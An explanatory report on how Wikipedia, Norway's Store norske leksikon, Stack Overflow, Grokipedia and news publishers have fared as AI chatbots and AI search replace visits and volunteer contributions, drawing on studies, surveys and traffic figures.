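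If the editors had still disagreed, any of them could have opened a request for comment, which invites other volunteers to join the discussion, usually for 30 days. An uninvolved editor would then have summed up the result, giving more weight to arguments based on the rules than to the number of people on each side. During a dispute, nobody may reverse others' edits to the same page more than three times in 24 hours, and administrators, who are also volunteers, can lock the page.

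The rules that kept out Messer-Kruse's correction also keep out people with worthless theories about Haymarket, and the editors could not easily tell the difference. A specialist needed about two years and a magazine essay to change one passage. Most corrections are much simpler, so the case is a poor guide to how often this kind of difficulty arises. But it shows that Wikipedia follows the published consensus, including its mistakes.

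The Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that runs the site, received about $185 million in the year to June 2024, mostly in small donations from millions of readers. It spends the money on servers, software, legal work and grants to volunteer groups, and does not pay people to write articles. Anyone may copy the articles under a free licence, so the text could remain available if the foundation closed.

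### How accurate Wikipedia is

In 2005 the journal Nature sent pairs of articles on scientific subjects, one from Wikipedia and one from Britannica, to specialists without telling them which was which. The specialists returned 42 usable reviews. They found 162 factual errors, omissions or misleading statements in Wikipedia and 123 in Britannica, or about four per article in Wikipedia and three in Britannica. Each encyclopedia had four serious errors. Many newspapers reported the result as a near tie, although Wikipedia had almost a third more mistakes.

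Britannica's editors published a rebuttal in March 2006 and asked Nature to retract the article. They objected that Nature had sent reviewers fragments of articles and had taken some text from Britannica publications other than the main encyclopedia. One reviewer had criticised omissions after seeing only the 350-word introduction to a 6,000-word article on lipids. Britannica also maintained that dozens of the statements marked as errors were correct, and that Nature had not checked its reviewers' claims. Nature refused, and replied that the reviewers had not known which encyclopedia they were reading, so their mistakes should have affected both about equally.

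Blind review protects against prejudice for or against Wikipedia, but it does not help if reviewers receive only parts of one encyclopedia's articles. Britannica's strongest complaint therefore implies that the gap in accuracy was wider than Nature reported. The study still surprised many people by finding that a four-year-old site written by volunteers was anywhere near as accurate as Britannica. But the study covered only science, which attracts many knowledgeable volunteers.

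Later studies reached different results depending on what they compared Wikipedia with. In 2014 Kräenbring and colleagues compared its information on 100 drugs with pharmacology textbooks and found it 99.7% accurate but only 84% complete. The same year, Hasty and colleagues compared articles on ten costly medical conditions with the research literature and found contradictions in nine of them. Textbooks contain settled facts, whereas published studies often conflict, so the second test was much harder to pass. The missing 16% may matter more to a patient than the rare error, since an accurate article can still leave out a dangerous side effect.

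Shane Greenstein and Feng Zhu compared the political slant of Wikipedia and Britannica in almost 4,000 pairs of articles on American politics by counting phrases that Democrats or Republicans in Congress favour. Wikipedia's articles leaned further towards the Democrats. Much of the difference came from the greater length of Wikipedia's articles, and those that volunteers had revised most were closer in slant to Britannica's. Heavy editing seems to improve an article, which suggests that Wikipedia is weakest on subjects that few people edit.

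### What volunteers leave out

Wikipedia's volunteers write about what interests them. An Oxford study of Wikipedia articles linked to a particular place found that 84% were about Europe or North America, and that no African or South American country had as many as Antarctica. Only 13% of the English edition's contributors were women in 2011. *How to Build an Encyclopedia for the 21st Century* (Bolstad and Pettersen, 2019) reports these figures. Bolstad and Pettersen edit Norway's national encyclopedia, so they have an interest in pointing out a rival's faults, but Wikipedia's own volunteers have long acknowledged both problems.

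The number of Wikipedia volunteers also fell, long before chatbots. The English edition had about 51,000 people making at least five edits a month in 2007, and about 31,000 in 2013. The decline then levelled off, and the number making more than 100 edits a month settled at just below 3,500 around 2015. Norwegian Wikipedia went from almost 700 active editors in 2009 to fewer than 400 in 2015.

Halfaker and colleagues traced much of the decline in English Wikipedia's editors to the way the site handled its popularity. Vandalism had grown, and volunteers built software to reverse bad edits quickly. The software also made it easy to reject newcomers' clumsy but well-meant edits, so fewer newcomers stayed, even though about the same share of them meant well as before. Meanwhile, the number of articles kept growing, which left fewer people looking after more text.

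### How Norway's encyclopedia lost its publisher

*Store norske leksikon* (SNL), the Great Norwegian Encyclopedia, descends from a work that began to appear in 1906. Encyclopedias in Norway were commercial products. *Knowledge for Sale* (Berg and Rem, 2014) describes how even one produced by left-wing idealists ended up competing in the same market on the same terms. The publisher Kunnskapsforlaget made large profits from SNL's first three editions. The fourth, with 150,000 articles in 16 volumes, appeared between 2005 and 2007 and almost bankrupted the company.

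SNL had been online since 2000, behind a paywall. In 2009 Kunnskapsforlaget made it free and sold advertising, which paid only a fraction of the cost. In 2010 the company announced that it would drop the encyclopedia. The government rejected a request for money. "Running an encyclopedia is not a natural task for the state", the culture minister told parliament, and several politicians thought public money would be wasted on a competitor to Wikipedia.

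Two private foundations took over the text: Fritt Ord, which promotes freedom of expression, and the foundation tied to the bank DnB NOR. At first they offered only a temporary reprieve, newsinenglish.no reported. They hired a young editorial team and spent 2011 to 2013 finding out whether anyone would finance a signed and edited encyclopedia on the web. In May 2013 the project became a non-profit company. The two foundations held 40% each and the Norwegian Academy of Science and Letters 20%, according to Store norske leksikon's *Årsrapport 2013*.

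Permanent funding nearly came too late. The universities had agreed to share responsibility if the state's culture budget covered running costs, but in early 2014 neither had paid. Store norske leksikon got through that year on a loan of NOK 7.4 million from Fritt Ord. At the end of 2014 the universities and other institutions founded the association that has published the encyclopedia since. Without foundations that could wait four years for permanent funding, the universities would have had no working encyclopedia to adopt.

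### Signed articles and public money

SNL's editors divide the encyclopedia into thousands of categories and recruit one specialist, usually a university researcher, to look after each. The specialist's name, photograph and employer appear on the articles. Specialists publish changes directly, and an editor reads them afterwards, usually within a day or two. Any reader who registers under a full name can suggest a change, but the specialist or an editor must approve it before it appears. In early 2019 a staff of about ten worked with 766 specialists. By the start of 2023, 15 editors worked with 1,125, according to Store norske leksikon.

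The work pays poorly. In 2019 authors earned NOK 0.461 a character, or NOK 1,383 (roughly $140) for an article of 3,000 characters, which is about a page. Most specialists already have a university salary, and Norwegian law makes sharing knowledge with the public one of a university's duties.

SNL generally gives no references, because its editors regard the expert author as the source. Bolstad and Pettersen argue that references would slow down updating, and that in their experience readers trust an article less when its author seems to rely on other people. The first reason is more convincing, since the second rests on focus groups and school visits. A reader who doubts an SNL article can look up its author but cannot trace a particular claim to a document, which Wikipedia's rules are meant to make possible.

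In 2019 SNL's budget was just under €2 million, less than €0.40 per Norwegian. Members' fees, which depend on how many people each institution employs, supplied about 65% and the state budget 30%. Norwegian universities are mostly state-funded, so taxpayers pay for most of the encyclopedia, but a minister who disliked an article could directly cut only the 30% from the state budget. SNL also follows the Norwegian press's code of editorial independence, which bars its members and board from telling the editor-in-chief what to publish.

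SNL had tens of thousands of users a month before 2009 and almost 300,000 soon after the paywall came down. This first jump came from free access, before the universities were involved. Readers opened about 23 million articles in 2009 and 80 million in 2018, at a cost of about 2.5 euro cents each. SNL counted 112 million in 2021 and 107 million in 2022, when the figure was about 20 per resident. Google and schools contributed a good deal to the later growth. Google sent 89% of visits in 2018, and by that year all schools could let pupils use SNL in final exams.

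For an encyclopedia, being easy to find matters as much as having good articles. Allkunne, an encyclopedia in Nynorsk, the less used of Norway's two written standards, had good articles that few people came across through Google. Readers opened its articles 0.9 million times in 2021. SNL absorbed 1,911 of them, and by 2022 readers were opening SNL's Nynorsk articles 5.2 million times a year, though most of those articles were SNL's own. SNL has absorbed other specialist works in the same way, which also keeps them from disappearing when their publishers lose interest.

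In a 2022 survey for SNL, 82% of those who knew the encyclopedia trusted it more than Wikipedia. The survey did not measure accuracy, and no test like Nature's has compared the two encyclopedias. Among respondents aged 60 or over, 35% wrongly believed that experts wrote Wikipedia.

Denmark followed a similar path. The publisher Gyldendal decided to discontinue its national encyclopedia, *Den Store Danske*, and in 2019 a new non-profit, Lex, took it over and adopted SNL's publishing software. SNL had spent about €2.5 million on that software over eight years, so Lex avoided the expense of building its own.

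### What each encyclopedia kept

| | Expert authorship | Coverage | Free access | Who is responsible for an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britannica in print | Yes | Broad, but limited to 32 volumes | Only in libraries | The publisher |
| Britannica online | Yes | Broad, with no limit on pages | Much of it, with advertising | The publisher |
| Encarta | Licensed text and paid editors | About 62,000 articles | Partly | Microsoft, until it closed the site |
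| Wikipedia | Not required | By far the largest, but uneven | All of it | No one person; volunteers correct it in public |
| SNL | Yes, signed | About 183,000 articles, including medicine | All of it | A named author and an editor-in-chief |

Wikipedia and SNL compete less directly than the Norwegian politicians assumed in 2010. The Norwegian Wikipedia has nearly 700,000 articles, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *KI-søk kan true Wikipedias modell* (2026), almost four times as many as SNL. It is stronger on celebrities, places and current events. SNL admits only subjects of national or academic importance, and its medical articles often have far more readers than Wikipedia's. In 2022 the two sites' lists of ten most-read articles had no subject in common. SNL can be selective partly because Wikipedia covers the rest for free, and Wikipedia's volunteers often cite SNL as a source.

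The Norwegian model suits a small country whose universities are publicly funded and whose language has no large commercial encyclopedia. An English-language version would be harder to organise, since no group of universities has a duty to all the world's English readers. It would also compete with Britannica and the strongest edition of Wikipedia.

### Rules for writing with AI, and for answering with it

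SNL's reliance on Google has become a weakness now that search engines write answers themselves. Its editor-in-chief, Erik Bolstad, says that AI hits publishers of dry factual text hardest, and SNL is seeing the biggest change in reading habits since it went online (Hoff, 2026, *Raser over KI-skraping*). He also worries that AI systems cite SNL wrongly. Ole Kaag Mølgaard, who runs Lex, said Google had once been a "helpful librarian" and called its new AI search alarming (Enstrøm, 2026, *Efter stor Google-opdatering*). Wikipedia's human page views fell by about 8% in a year (FlowingData, 2025).

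*Editorial Alignment* (Enni, Bilstrup and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the policies of Nordic knowledge institutions and found that both SNL and Lex ban AI-generated articles, as the English Wikipedia now does. SNL bans them because a language model predicts likely words without checking them against sources. Lex allows AI in internal work if a person reviews the result. Before its ban, SNL had experimented with machine-generated prose in more than 20,000 articles, for instance to cover all 11,000 known bird species after researchers had written about the most important ones.

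Few institutions have comparable rules for chatbots that use those articles to answer readers' questions. Sweden's *Nationalencyklopedin* offers schools and the public an assistant called AI-Martin, and Britannica also has a chatbot. Enni and colleagues found no published standards for how either chatbot should present the encyclopedia's content or handle contested subjects, though the Swedish publisher was working on a policy. SNL built a chatbot but decided not to launch it because current models "hallucinate too much", meaning they invent facts.

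SNL's usual safeguards would not work for a chatbot. An answer that combines five signed articles has no author, and the editors would have too many answers to check afterwards. They already review several hundred changes a day, and a chatbot would produce about 2,900 answers a day if readers asked it one question for every hundred articles they opened in 2022. The editors would have to set the rules in advance.

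Enni and colleagues tried to write such rules with an unnamed Nordic encyclopedia. In each of two workshops, four senior editors discussed a prototype that drew only on the encyclopedia's own articles. For the second, in spring 2026, each editor corrected three real answers. One reader had asked about train times, and the chatbot had described the history of the stations before admitting that it could not help. Another answer, about a form of neurodivergence, was accurate but left out context, and the editors feared it would reinforce prejudice. One editor said, "you have to consider the chatbot to be part of the encyclopedia".

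The researchers then showed the editors answers in deliberately unsuitable styles, including one full of emojis. The editors rejected anything chatty or condescending and objected to addressing the reader directly. They ended with five values and twelve rules, such as opening with a summary and defining essential terms. To match, the developers replaced the chatbot's conversational style with one close to that of an ordinary encyclopedia article.

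The exercise dealt with tone and structure more than accuracy, and it did not measure whether the new answers contained fewer errors. It gave the editors influence but not control, because management owns the project and can set aside their rules without asking them. Management also wanted a more accessible style for young readers than the editors did.

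## Wikipedia and Stack Overflow after chatbots

The editors of Norway's encyclopedia could decide not to launch a chatbot, but volunteers who publish under a free licence have no say over the chatbots that other people build from their work. Wikipedia and Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, are both knowledge commons, bodies of knowledge that such volunteers build and anyone may use. Since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, the number of new questions on Stack Overflow has fallen by 99%. Wikipedia has lost some readers, but there is little sign so far that volunteers have stopped writing it.

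### How a commons loses contributors

Volunteer-written sites such as Wikipedia draw their writers from their readers. Someone who looks up a town and sees an outdated population figure might correct it, and perhaps come back to fix something else. A search engine that lists links sends readers to the article, where they can do this. An AI answer gives the population directly, so the reader never sees the article or its "edit" button. Researchers call this the paradox of re-use. Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2024) note in *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* that Google was already using Wikipedia's text this way in its search results before chatbots existed.

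Suppose an online encyclopedia has a million readers a month, and one in 10,000 starts to edit, adding 100 new editors a month. If 2% of editors leave each month, their number settles at 5,000, when 100 leave and 100 join each month. Now suppose AI answers take away a fifth of the readers.

| | Readers a month | New editors a month | Editors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1,000,000 | 100 | 5,000 |
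| One year later | 800,000 | 80 | 4,785 |
| Five years later | 800,000 | 80 | 4,298 |
| In the long run | 800,000 | 80 | 4,000 |

In this example, the encyclopedia has lost 20% of its readers after a year but only 4% of its editors, so a stable number of editors in the first years is weak evidence about the long-term effect. The example assumes that the lost readers were as likely to edit as the others. People who only wanted to look up a date were probably less likely to edit, which would make the loss of editors smaller. The loss would be larger if having fewer editors left articles out of date and this drove away more readers.

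A question-and-answer site reacts to chatbots much faster than an encyclopedia does, because its users contribute simply by asking. When a programmer takes a question to a chatbot, Stack Overflow loses the question that day, and any answers it would have attracted. *The consequences of generative AI for online knowledge communities* raises the possibility that chatbots could in theory have had the opposite effect, by helping volunteers answer more questions.

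### The first months after ChatGPT

Stack Overflow opened in 2008. Programmers post questions, other programmers answer them, and readers vote posts up or down. The site has collected about 24 million questions and 36 million answers, according to the marketing news site PPC Land (2026).

Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues estimated ChatGPT's effect on Stack Overflow using a difference-in-differences comparison. They compared the number of weekly posts (questions and answers) on Stack Overflow from January 2022 to May 2023 with the number on four sites where they expected ChatGPT to matter less. They chose two mathematics sites, one for university-level questions and one for research, because the free version of ChatGPT was then poor at mathematics. They chose Segmentfault, a Chinese programming site, and the Russian version of Stack Overflow because OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in China or Russia.

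Posts on Stack Overflow fell by an average of 15% relative to four other sites in the six months after ChatGPT's release. The gap widened as more people took up ChatGPT, and reached about 25% by the end of April 2023. Weekly posts dropped from around 60,000 to 40,000 in those six months. They had been falling by about 7,000 a year since 2016, a rate at which the same drop would have taken nearly three years.

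The 25% is probably an underestimate. Some mathematicians used ChatGPT too, and some Russian and Chinese programmers reached it through VPNs. Any posts that the comparison sites lost to ChatGPT make Stack Overflow's loss look smaller. The war in Ukraine also affected Russian users in 2022, but leaving out the Russian and Chinese sites did not change the result much.

Questions alone fell by about 10%, an estimate that could more easily be due to chance, so much of the early loss was in answers. Experienced users in particular cut back on answering, and Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues suggest this was because fewer visitors meant less recognition for a good answer. Posts by first-time users fell by only about 8%, compared with roughly 22% for people who had posted between one and 100 times before.

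The share of Stack Overflow posts with more negative than positive votes hardly changed, so ChatGPT had not simply removed the bad ones. Posting fell most for widely used programming languages such as Python and JavaScript, which supplied the most text for training language models.

### From 100,000 questions a month to fewer than 1,000

Nobody can extend that comparison to later years, because Russian and Chinese programmers have since gained capable chatbots of their own and the models have become good at mathematics. The raw counts are still striking. Cornelißen (2026), in *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat*, took these from Stack Overflow's public database:

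| Month | New questions |
|---|---|
| March 2014, the peak | 207,169 |
| November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared | 109,120 |
| December 2024 | 17,915 |
| December 2025 | 4,166 |
| August 2026 | 1,019 |
| September 2026 | 969 |

The database had 808 questions for October up to the 24th, or a little over 1,000 for the full month at that rate. Counts for a single month vary with the date of the query. PPC Land gives 3,314 for December 2025 and 1,442 for July 2026, while Cornelißen found 1,175 for that July. Both sources leave out questions that users or moderators have deleted. These differences do not affect the overall trend.

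Questions also measure only new contributions. Many people may still read old answers, either on the site or in a chatbot's reworded version.

### Strict moderation and the decline before ChatGPT

Stack Overflow had lost nearly half its monthly questions by the time ChatGPT appeared. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Stack overflow is almost dead* dates the start of the decline to about 2014 and suggests that changes in moderation may have contributed. Volunteers with enough reputation can close a question as a duplicate or off topic, and many beginners found them unfriendly. PPC Land cites research on 968 posts by new users, 49% of which were closed, got no response or were downvoted without explanation. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *Are LLMs making StackOverflow irrelevant?*, some programmers had also moved to video tutorials and, from around 2020, to Discord and Telegram groups, where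 asking was easier.

These causes are real but too small to explain what happened next. The number of questions fell by 28% between 2020 and 2022, or about 15% a year. The pandemic had pushed up the 2020 total, so 15% is a high estimate of the underlying decline. Even if questions had kept falling at that rate after November 2022, programmers would have asked about 58,000 in September 2026 instead of 969.

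Moderation may still have made the collapse worse. Programmers put up with closed questions and curt replies when they had nowhere better to go, until chatbots offered an alternative that answered in seconds. Vincent Schmalbach, a freelance developer who used to visit the site ten times a day, told ITPro in *If it would go away tomorrow, I wouldn't even notice it* (2026) that people had accepted the moderation problems and that AI killed the site. A friendlier Stack Overflow might have kept more of its regulars, but there is no comparable site with gentler rules to test this.

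Schmalbach now reads discussions on GitHub, where developers store code and report bugs to its maintainers. Some of Stack Overflow's public conversation has probably moved there. But *Coding Alone?*, a 2026 study of GitHub, finds that the link between how much developers produce and how much they take part in public reviews and comments has weakened there too.

### Which questions people still ask

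Easy questions were the first that programmers stopped asking on Stack Overflow. *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied more than two million questions posted there from 2020 to 2025. An AI model graded a random sample of 54,600, mostly about Python, as basic, intermediate or advanced. The share of basic questions fell from a third before ChatGPT to 7% three years later, while the advanced share rose from 15% to 54%. The code included with questions also became more complex.

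Stack Overflow lost easy questions mainly in topics it had already covered heavily, such as loops in Python, where chatbots had plenty of examples to learn from. Rarer topics made up a larger share of questions than before. Han and colleagues repeated their topic analysis for 2019 to 2022 and found no similar shift, so the change was probably not part of an older trend.

Advanced questions appear to have fallen in number on Stack Overflow, even though they make up a larger share of the much smaller total. If the shares that Han and colleagues found hold for the whole site, programmers asked about 16,000 advanced questions in November 2022 and about 2,200 in December 2025, a fall of 86%. Stack Overflow's chief executive, Prashanth Chandrasekar, has described the change more reassuringly. "The complex questions still get asked on Stack because there's no other place," he said, in a remark that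 Oh quotes in *Stack Overflow's forum is dead thanks to AI*.

The site may also be losing the people best able to answer them. Kenny Ching of the University of Auckland followed 24,304 contributors for 17 months and found that those with the highest reputations withdrew at an accelerating rate, according to The News International's *AI is driving experts away from online communities, research finds* (2026). By contrast, del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found that in the first six months after ChatGPT's release, posting fell less among the most prolific users (15%) than among those with fewer posts.

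### A company that outlived its forum

Stack Overflow's business has done better than its forum. The Dutch company Prosus bought it for $1.8 billion in 2021. According to Oh, its annual revenue has roughly doubled since 2022, to $115 million. Its annual loss shrank from $84 million to $22 million, partly because it laid off many of its staff. It once depended on advertising, but most of its money now comes from products for companies, above all Stack Internal, a private question-and-answer system with an AI assistant, which about 25,000 organisations use.

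Stack Overflow also sells access to its archive. Chandrasekar told ITPro that its data partners include Google Cloud, OpenAI and Microsoft. The archive is valuable, but answers about software go out of date, and few people now add new ones. The company's bargaining position is also limited because contributors published their posts under Creative Commons licences that already let others copy them.

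In October 2026 Stack Overflow responded to reports of its death in a blog post, which Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026) reproduces. The company argued that critics mistake "a change in how people access knowledge" for the loss of that knowledge. In its latest survey, 64% of developers said they visited the site less often for simple questions, though some said they came to check AI-generated answers. The company has also launched a test version of a site where AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for users, can exchange and verify solutions.

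The company is right about the existing answers, which survive on the site and in AI models trained on them. But when a programmer solves a new problem with a chatbot, the solution stays in a private conversation. Cornelißen points out that five colleagues may each ask the same question and get slightly different replies. A Stack Overflow page, by contrast, carried a date, rival answers and comments warning that a solution no longer worked. The AI company can see all five conversations, but its competitors and the public cannot. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues warn that this favours the companies that already have the most users.

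They also expected a shortage of fresh public data to hold back future models. The share of developers using AI tools still rose from 44% in 2023 to 79% in 2025, according to Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026). Models can also learn from documentation, published code and running programs to see whether they work, so the loss of Stack Overflow may hurt the public more than AI companies.

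### Wikipedia's readers

The Wikimedia Foundation estimates that Wikipedia's human page views were 8% lower in the spring and summer of 2025 than in the same months a year earlier. It revised its counts to get this figure after noticing an unusual surge of apparently human visitors from Brazil, many of whom turned out to be bots built to look like people. The estimate depends on how well the Foundation can recognise bots, and some of the visitors it still counts as human may be bots too. PPC Land reports that total visits rose over the year because crawler traffic more than replaced the lost human visits.

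The 8% includes every cause of lost readership. The Foundation has pointed to young people looking for information in online videos as well as to AI. A University of Washington paper finds that Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, cut search referrals to Wikipedia by about 5%. *What Wikipedia Reveals About AI Overviews And Web Traffic* (Southern, 2026) reports that Google disputes the measure. Even if every visit to Wikipedia began with a search, a 5% loss of referrals would explain only about five of the eight percentage points. People who ask a chatbot without searching may account for some of the rest.

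Crawlers also raise Wikipedia's costs. Human readers mostly open the same popular pages, which the Foundation stores on servers close to readers. Crawlers copy everything, including obscure pages that are more expensive to deliver because only the main data centres hold them. The Foundation reported in April 2025 that bots accounted for about 35% of page views but 65% of its most expensive traffic. Its bandwidth for images and video had grown by 50% since January 2024, mainly because programs were collecting them for AI.

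### Wikipedia's editors

Fewer readers should eventually mean fewer new editors, but there is little evidence of this. *Exploring the impact of ChatGPT on Wikipedia engagement* (Reeves, Yin and Simperl, 2024) compared twelve language editions, six of them in languages spoken mainly where ChatGPT was not available. Page views grew in both groups, though generally by less where people could use ChatGPT. The study found little effect on the number of edits or editors, but it covers only the early period, when few people used chatbots in place of an encyclopedia.

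*Wikipedia Contributions in the Wake of ChatGPT* (2025), by Lyu, Siderius and colleagues, measured how closely Wikipedia articles resembled what ChatGPT wrote on the same subjects. Among newly created, popular articles, those that ChatGPT could imitate well lost more views and edits after its release than the others. We would expect this pattern if AI were replacing the commons, and it resembles the loss of easy questions on Stack Overflow. But the finding is a difference between articles, so some editors may have moved from one kind to the other without leaving Wikipedia.

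Elisabet Carrera, the head of Wikimedia Norway, says that AI search undercuts Wikipedia's model, Teknisk Ukeblad reports. Her concern is reasonable, but the English edition has lost editors before, and that loss had more to do with how the site treated newcomers than with a shortage of readers. This is some reason to be cautious about blaming AI for any future decline. To show that AI caused one, researchers would have to find that fewer readers were trying to edit, not just that fewer newcomers stayed.

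### Rules against machine-written articles

Chatbots also give volunteers more work. Anyone can now produce a plausible article in seconds, but an editor may need an hour to check its claims and references. In *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia* (2024), Brooks, Eggert and Peskoff ran AI-detection software on new English articles from August 2024. The software, set to wrongly flag only 1% of articles written before ChatGPT, flagged more than 5% of the new ones. According to InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект загрожує Вікіпедії* (2026), editors now spend time checking large numbers of such texts.

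Wikipedia editors normally discuss a doubtful article for a week before it is deleted, which is too slow for articles written by chatbots. In August 2025, editors of the English edition let administrators delete an article at once if it showed clear signs that nobody had reviewed a chatbot's output. These signs include references to nonexistent works and phrases addressed to the person who asked for the text. That November, editors adopted a guideline against using language models to write new articles from scratch.

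These rules are easiest to enforce against careless users. Someone who removes the telltale phrases and checks the references will probably not be caught, though the article may be better as a result. Stack Overflow had banned answers written by ChatGPT within a week or so of ChatGPT's release, for similar reasons. The ban kept out unreliable text, but it didn't give programmers a reason to keep using the site.

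Volunteers have also resisted AI from the Wikimedia Foundation. In June 2025 the Foundation paused a planned test of machine-written summaries at the top of articles after editors objected that the summaries would damage readers' trust.

### What AI companies pay Wikipedia for

Wikipedia's free licence lets AI companies use its text as long as they credit the source and share adapted text on the same terms. The Wikimedia Foundation therefore sells a service, Wikimedia Enterprise, launched in 2021, which delivers articles in a consistent format with rapid updates and guaranteed reliability. Companies that pay for it no longer need to crawl millions of pages, which reduces the load on Wikipedia's servers.

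Google became a customer in 2022. In January 2026 the Foundation announced that Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Perplexity were also customers. The Foundation has slowed access for certain scrapers, according to *Wikipedia is battling for the soul of the internet* (2026). This gives companies another reason to pay.

Enterprise earned about $3.4 million in the year to June 2024, before the newer customers joined. That was less than 2% of the Foundation's income. The Foundation has said it will cap Enterprise at 30% of its revenue to avoid depending on a few large companies. Donations remain far more important, and they depend on people visiting the site and seeing the appeals.

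Paid access cannot replace lost contributors either. *Wikipédia nourrit les IA, mais l'encyclopédie peut-elle survivre à leur appétit ?* (Claessens, 2026) describes AI systems that draw heavily on Wikipedia without always sending back readers, contributors or revenue. Wikimedia Enterprise helps with revenue, but money does not directly produce articles. A visible link beside an AI answer might do more to recruit editors, if people click on it.

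### Grokipedia, an encyclopedia without volunteers

Elon Musk's company xAI launched Grokipedia, an encyclopedia without volunteer writers, in October 2025. Musk, who considers Wikipedia politically biased, presented it as an alternative. The company's language model, Grok, writes the articles and chooses the sources. Readers can suggest corrections, which Grok accepts or rejects.

Grokipedia, xAI's encyclopedia, began as a partial copy of Wikipedia. Hadad, Loru and colleagues (2026) found in *Wikipedia and Grokipedia* that nearly all of its first 900,000 or so entries had a Wikipedia page with the same title. They used logistic regression to estimate how each of several features of a Wikipedia page changed its chance of inclusion. With the other features held constant, a page in the lowest of four readership groups had a 0.5% chance, and one in the highest had an 83% chance.

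Some Grokipedia entries carried a notice that Wikipedia was the source, and Hadad and colleagues treated the rest as rewritten. Grok was more likely to rewrite pages that had many references or that editors were disputing, and less likely to rewrite the most popular ones. The researchers also compared articles on American politics, geopolitics and conspiracy theories. They mapped who did what to whom in each text and found largely the same story in both encyclopedias. The opening sections differed more, and on some topics Grokipedia used more language of praise or conflict.

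Grokipedia has since become more independent. *Epistemic Substitution* compares 1,000 pairs of articles collected in September 2026, chosen from Wikipedia's most-edited pages. An AI model sorted almost 600,000 citations into eight types of source.

| | Wikipedia | Grokipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in words | 10,201 | 11,785 |
| Citations per 1,000 words | 34.0 | 21.8 |
| News reporting, share of citations | 43.5% | 30.9% |
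| Academic work, share of citations | 27% | 10% |
| Academic work in history and society articles | 36% | 14% |
| Academic work in science and technology articles | 35% | 25% |

Relative to its total citations, Grokipedia cites user-generated material, such as posts and personal blogs, almost five times as often as Wikipedia, and research by campaign groups and think tanks 2.7 times as often. The mix of sources differs most between the two encyclopedias in articles such as those on the Holocaust and the American Revolutionary War, and is nearly identical in those on Switzerland and San Francisco.

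The sorting was reliable for clear cases. Two people checked 150 citations on which two AI models had agreed. The two people agreed with each other on 135, and the main model matched them on 134 of those. They also checked 50 citations on which the models had disagreed, and agreed with each other on only 30% of them. The boundary between news and opinion is therefore uncertain. A count of source types also does not measure accuracy, since a government report can be a better source for a city's population than a journal article. But for history, where scholars have spent decades comparing documents, the fall from 36% to 14% gives readers good reason to be wary.

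Other comparisons described in *Epistemic Substitution* partly agree. Mohammadi and Yasseri found that about a third of Grokipedia's entries closely resembled Wikipedia's. The rewritten ones were longer, had fewer references per word and, on subjects such as religion and history, cited news outlets further to the right. Triedman and Mantzarlis counted more citations in Grokipedia to sites that Wikipedia's editors rate as generally unreliable. They also found more academic sites among Grokipedia's 100 most-cited domains, which seems to contradict the figures in the table. The difference probably arises because counting websites misses the many books that Wikipedia cites without a link.

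Vlahos and colleagues found Grokipedia's biographies of politicians to be more ideologically biased than Wikipedia's. They used language models as judges, so the finding needs confirmation from human readers.

Leung and Strumpf studied 1.4 million Wikipedia biographies and found that those with a counterpart in Grokipedia, a new rival, went on to receive more views and more human edits. Editing rose most where the two versions differed most. Publicity around Grokipedia's launch may explain some of this, and the effect may fade, but the findings suggest that some volunteers respond to a competing account by improving their own.

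### Why the two sites have fared differently

Part of the contrast arises because Stack Overflow's 99% fall is in contributions, while Wikipedia's 8% fall is in reading. A fair comparison would be between Stack Overflow's questions and Wikipedia's edits, but no study has found a fall in edits anywhere near as large as the fall in questions.

The most important difference between Stack Overflow and Wikipedia is probably why people contribute. Programmers usually post a question on Stack Overflow because their program does not work, and they no longer have a reason to post once a chatbot fixes it. Wikipedia's editors write about subjects that interest them, and they don't lose that interest because a chatbot can describe a battle or a railway line. Most people who only look things up on Wikipedia never contributed to it, so the site can lose many of them before it loses an editor.

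Programmers can also test a chatbot's answer by running the code. Someone who asks about a disputed historical event has no such quick check and may still want an article with sources. Programmers also took up AI early, and they had alternatives such as GitHub for problems that chatbots could not solve.

Wikipedia is also useful for recent events. Hadad and colleagues found that its volunteers concentrate on pages in the news, such as those on people who have just died or taken office. In the same weeks, people suggesting changes to Grokipedia focused on Musk, his companies and long-running controversies. A chatbot can answer a question about yesterday's election only if somebody has written about it, and Wikipedia's editors often do so within hours. Stack Overflow once did the same for new software, but programmers can now give a chatbot the official documentation.

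Both sites had a reputation for being unfriendly to newcomers, and both licensed their text for anyone to copy, so neither factor explains the difference between them. Money explains why the organisations survived better than it explains whether volunteers stayed, since Stack Overflow's owner found new customers while its forum emptied.

Wikipedia may be following a similar course more slowly. In the earlier example, the encyclopedia lost a fifth of its new editors at once but took five years to lose 14% of all its editors. Researchers would therefore see a decline sooner in the number of people who make their first edit each month than in the number of active editors, especially if they compared subjects that chatbots answer well with subjects they answer badly.

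## News publishers and AI answers

Losing readers harms Wikipedia slowly, but a news site that sells advertising loses money as soon as a reader stops coming, along with a chance to sell that person a subscription. Many news readers used to arrive through Google. In May 2024 Google introduced AI Overviews for all its American users, and in 2025 it added AI Mode, a conversational version of search. Visits to publishers through Google's links have since dropped sharply.

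### How many visits publishers have lost

The most widely quoted figure comes from Chartbeat, whose software counts page views for news sites. Google Search referrals to hundreds of publishers fell by 40% between July 2025 and July 2026, according to Southern (2026), in *Google Search Decline Steepened To 40% YoY For Publishers*. The decline was twice as steep as the year before, according to Abu-Fadel (2026), in *Publishers test AI search strategies as Google referrals fall 40%*. At those rates, a publisher that received 100 visits from Google in July 2024 would have received about 80 a year later and 48 in July 2026.

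Total readership has fallen much less than search traffic. Chartbeat's *Navigating the New Traffic Landscape* (2026) reports that page views from Google Search fell 34% between December 2024 and December 2025, but total page views across its network averaged 7.19 billion a week in 2025, only 6% below 2024. Most page views never came from Google. At news sites, about 40% come from readers clicking from one page to another on the same site.

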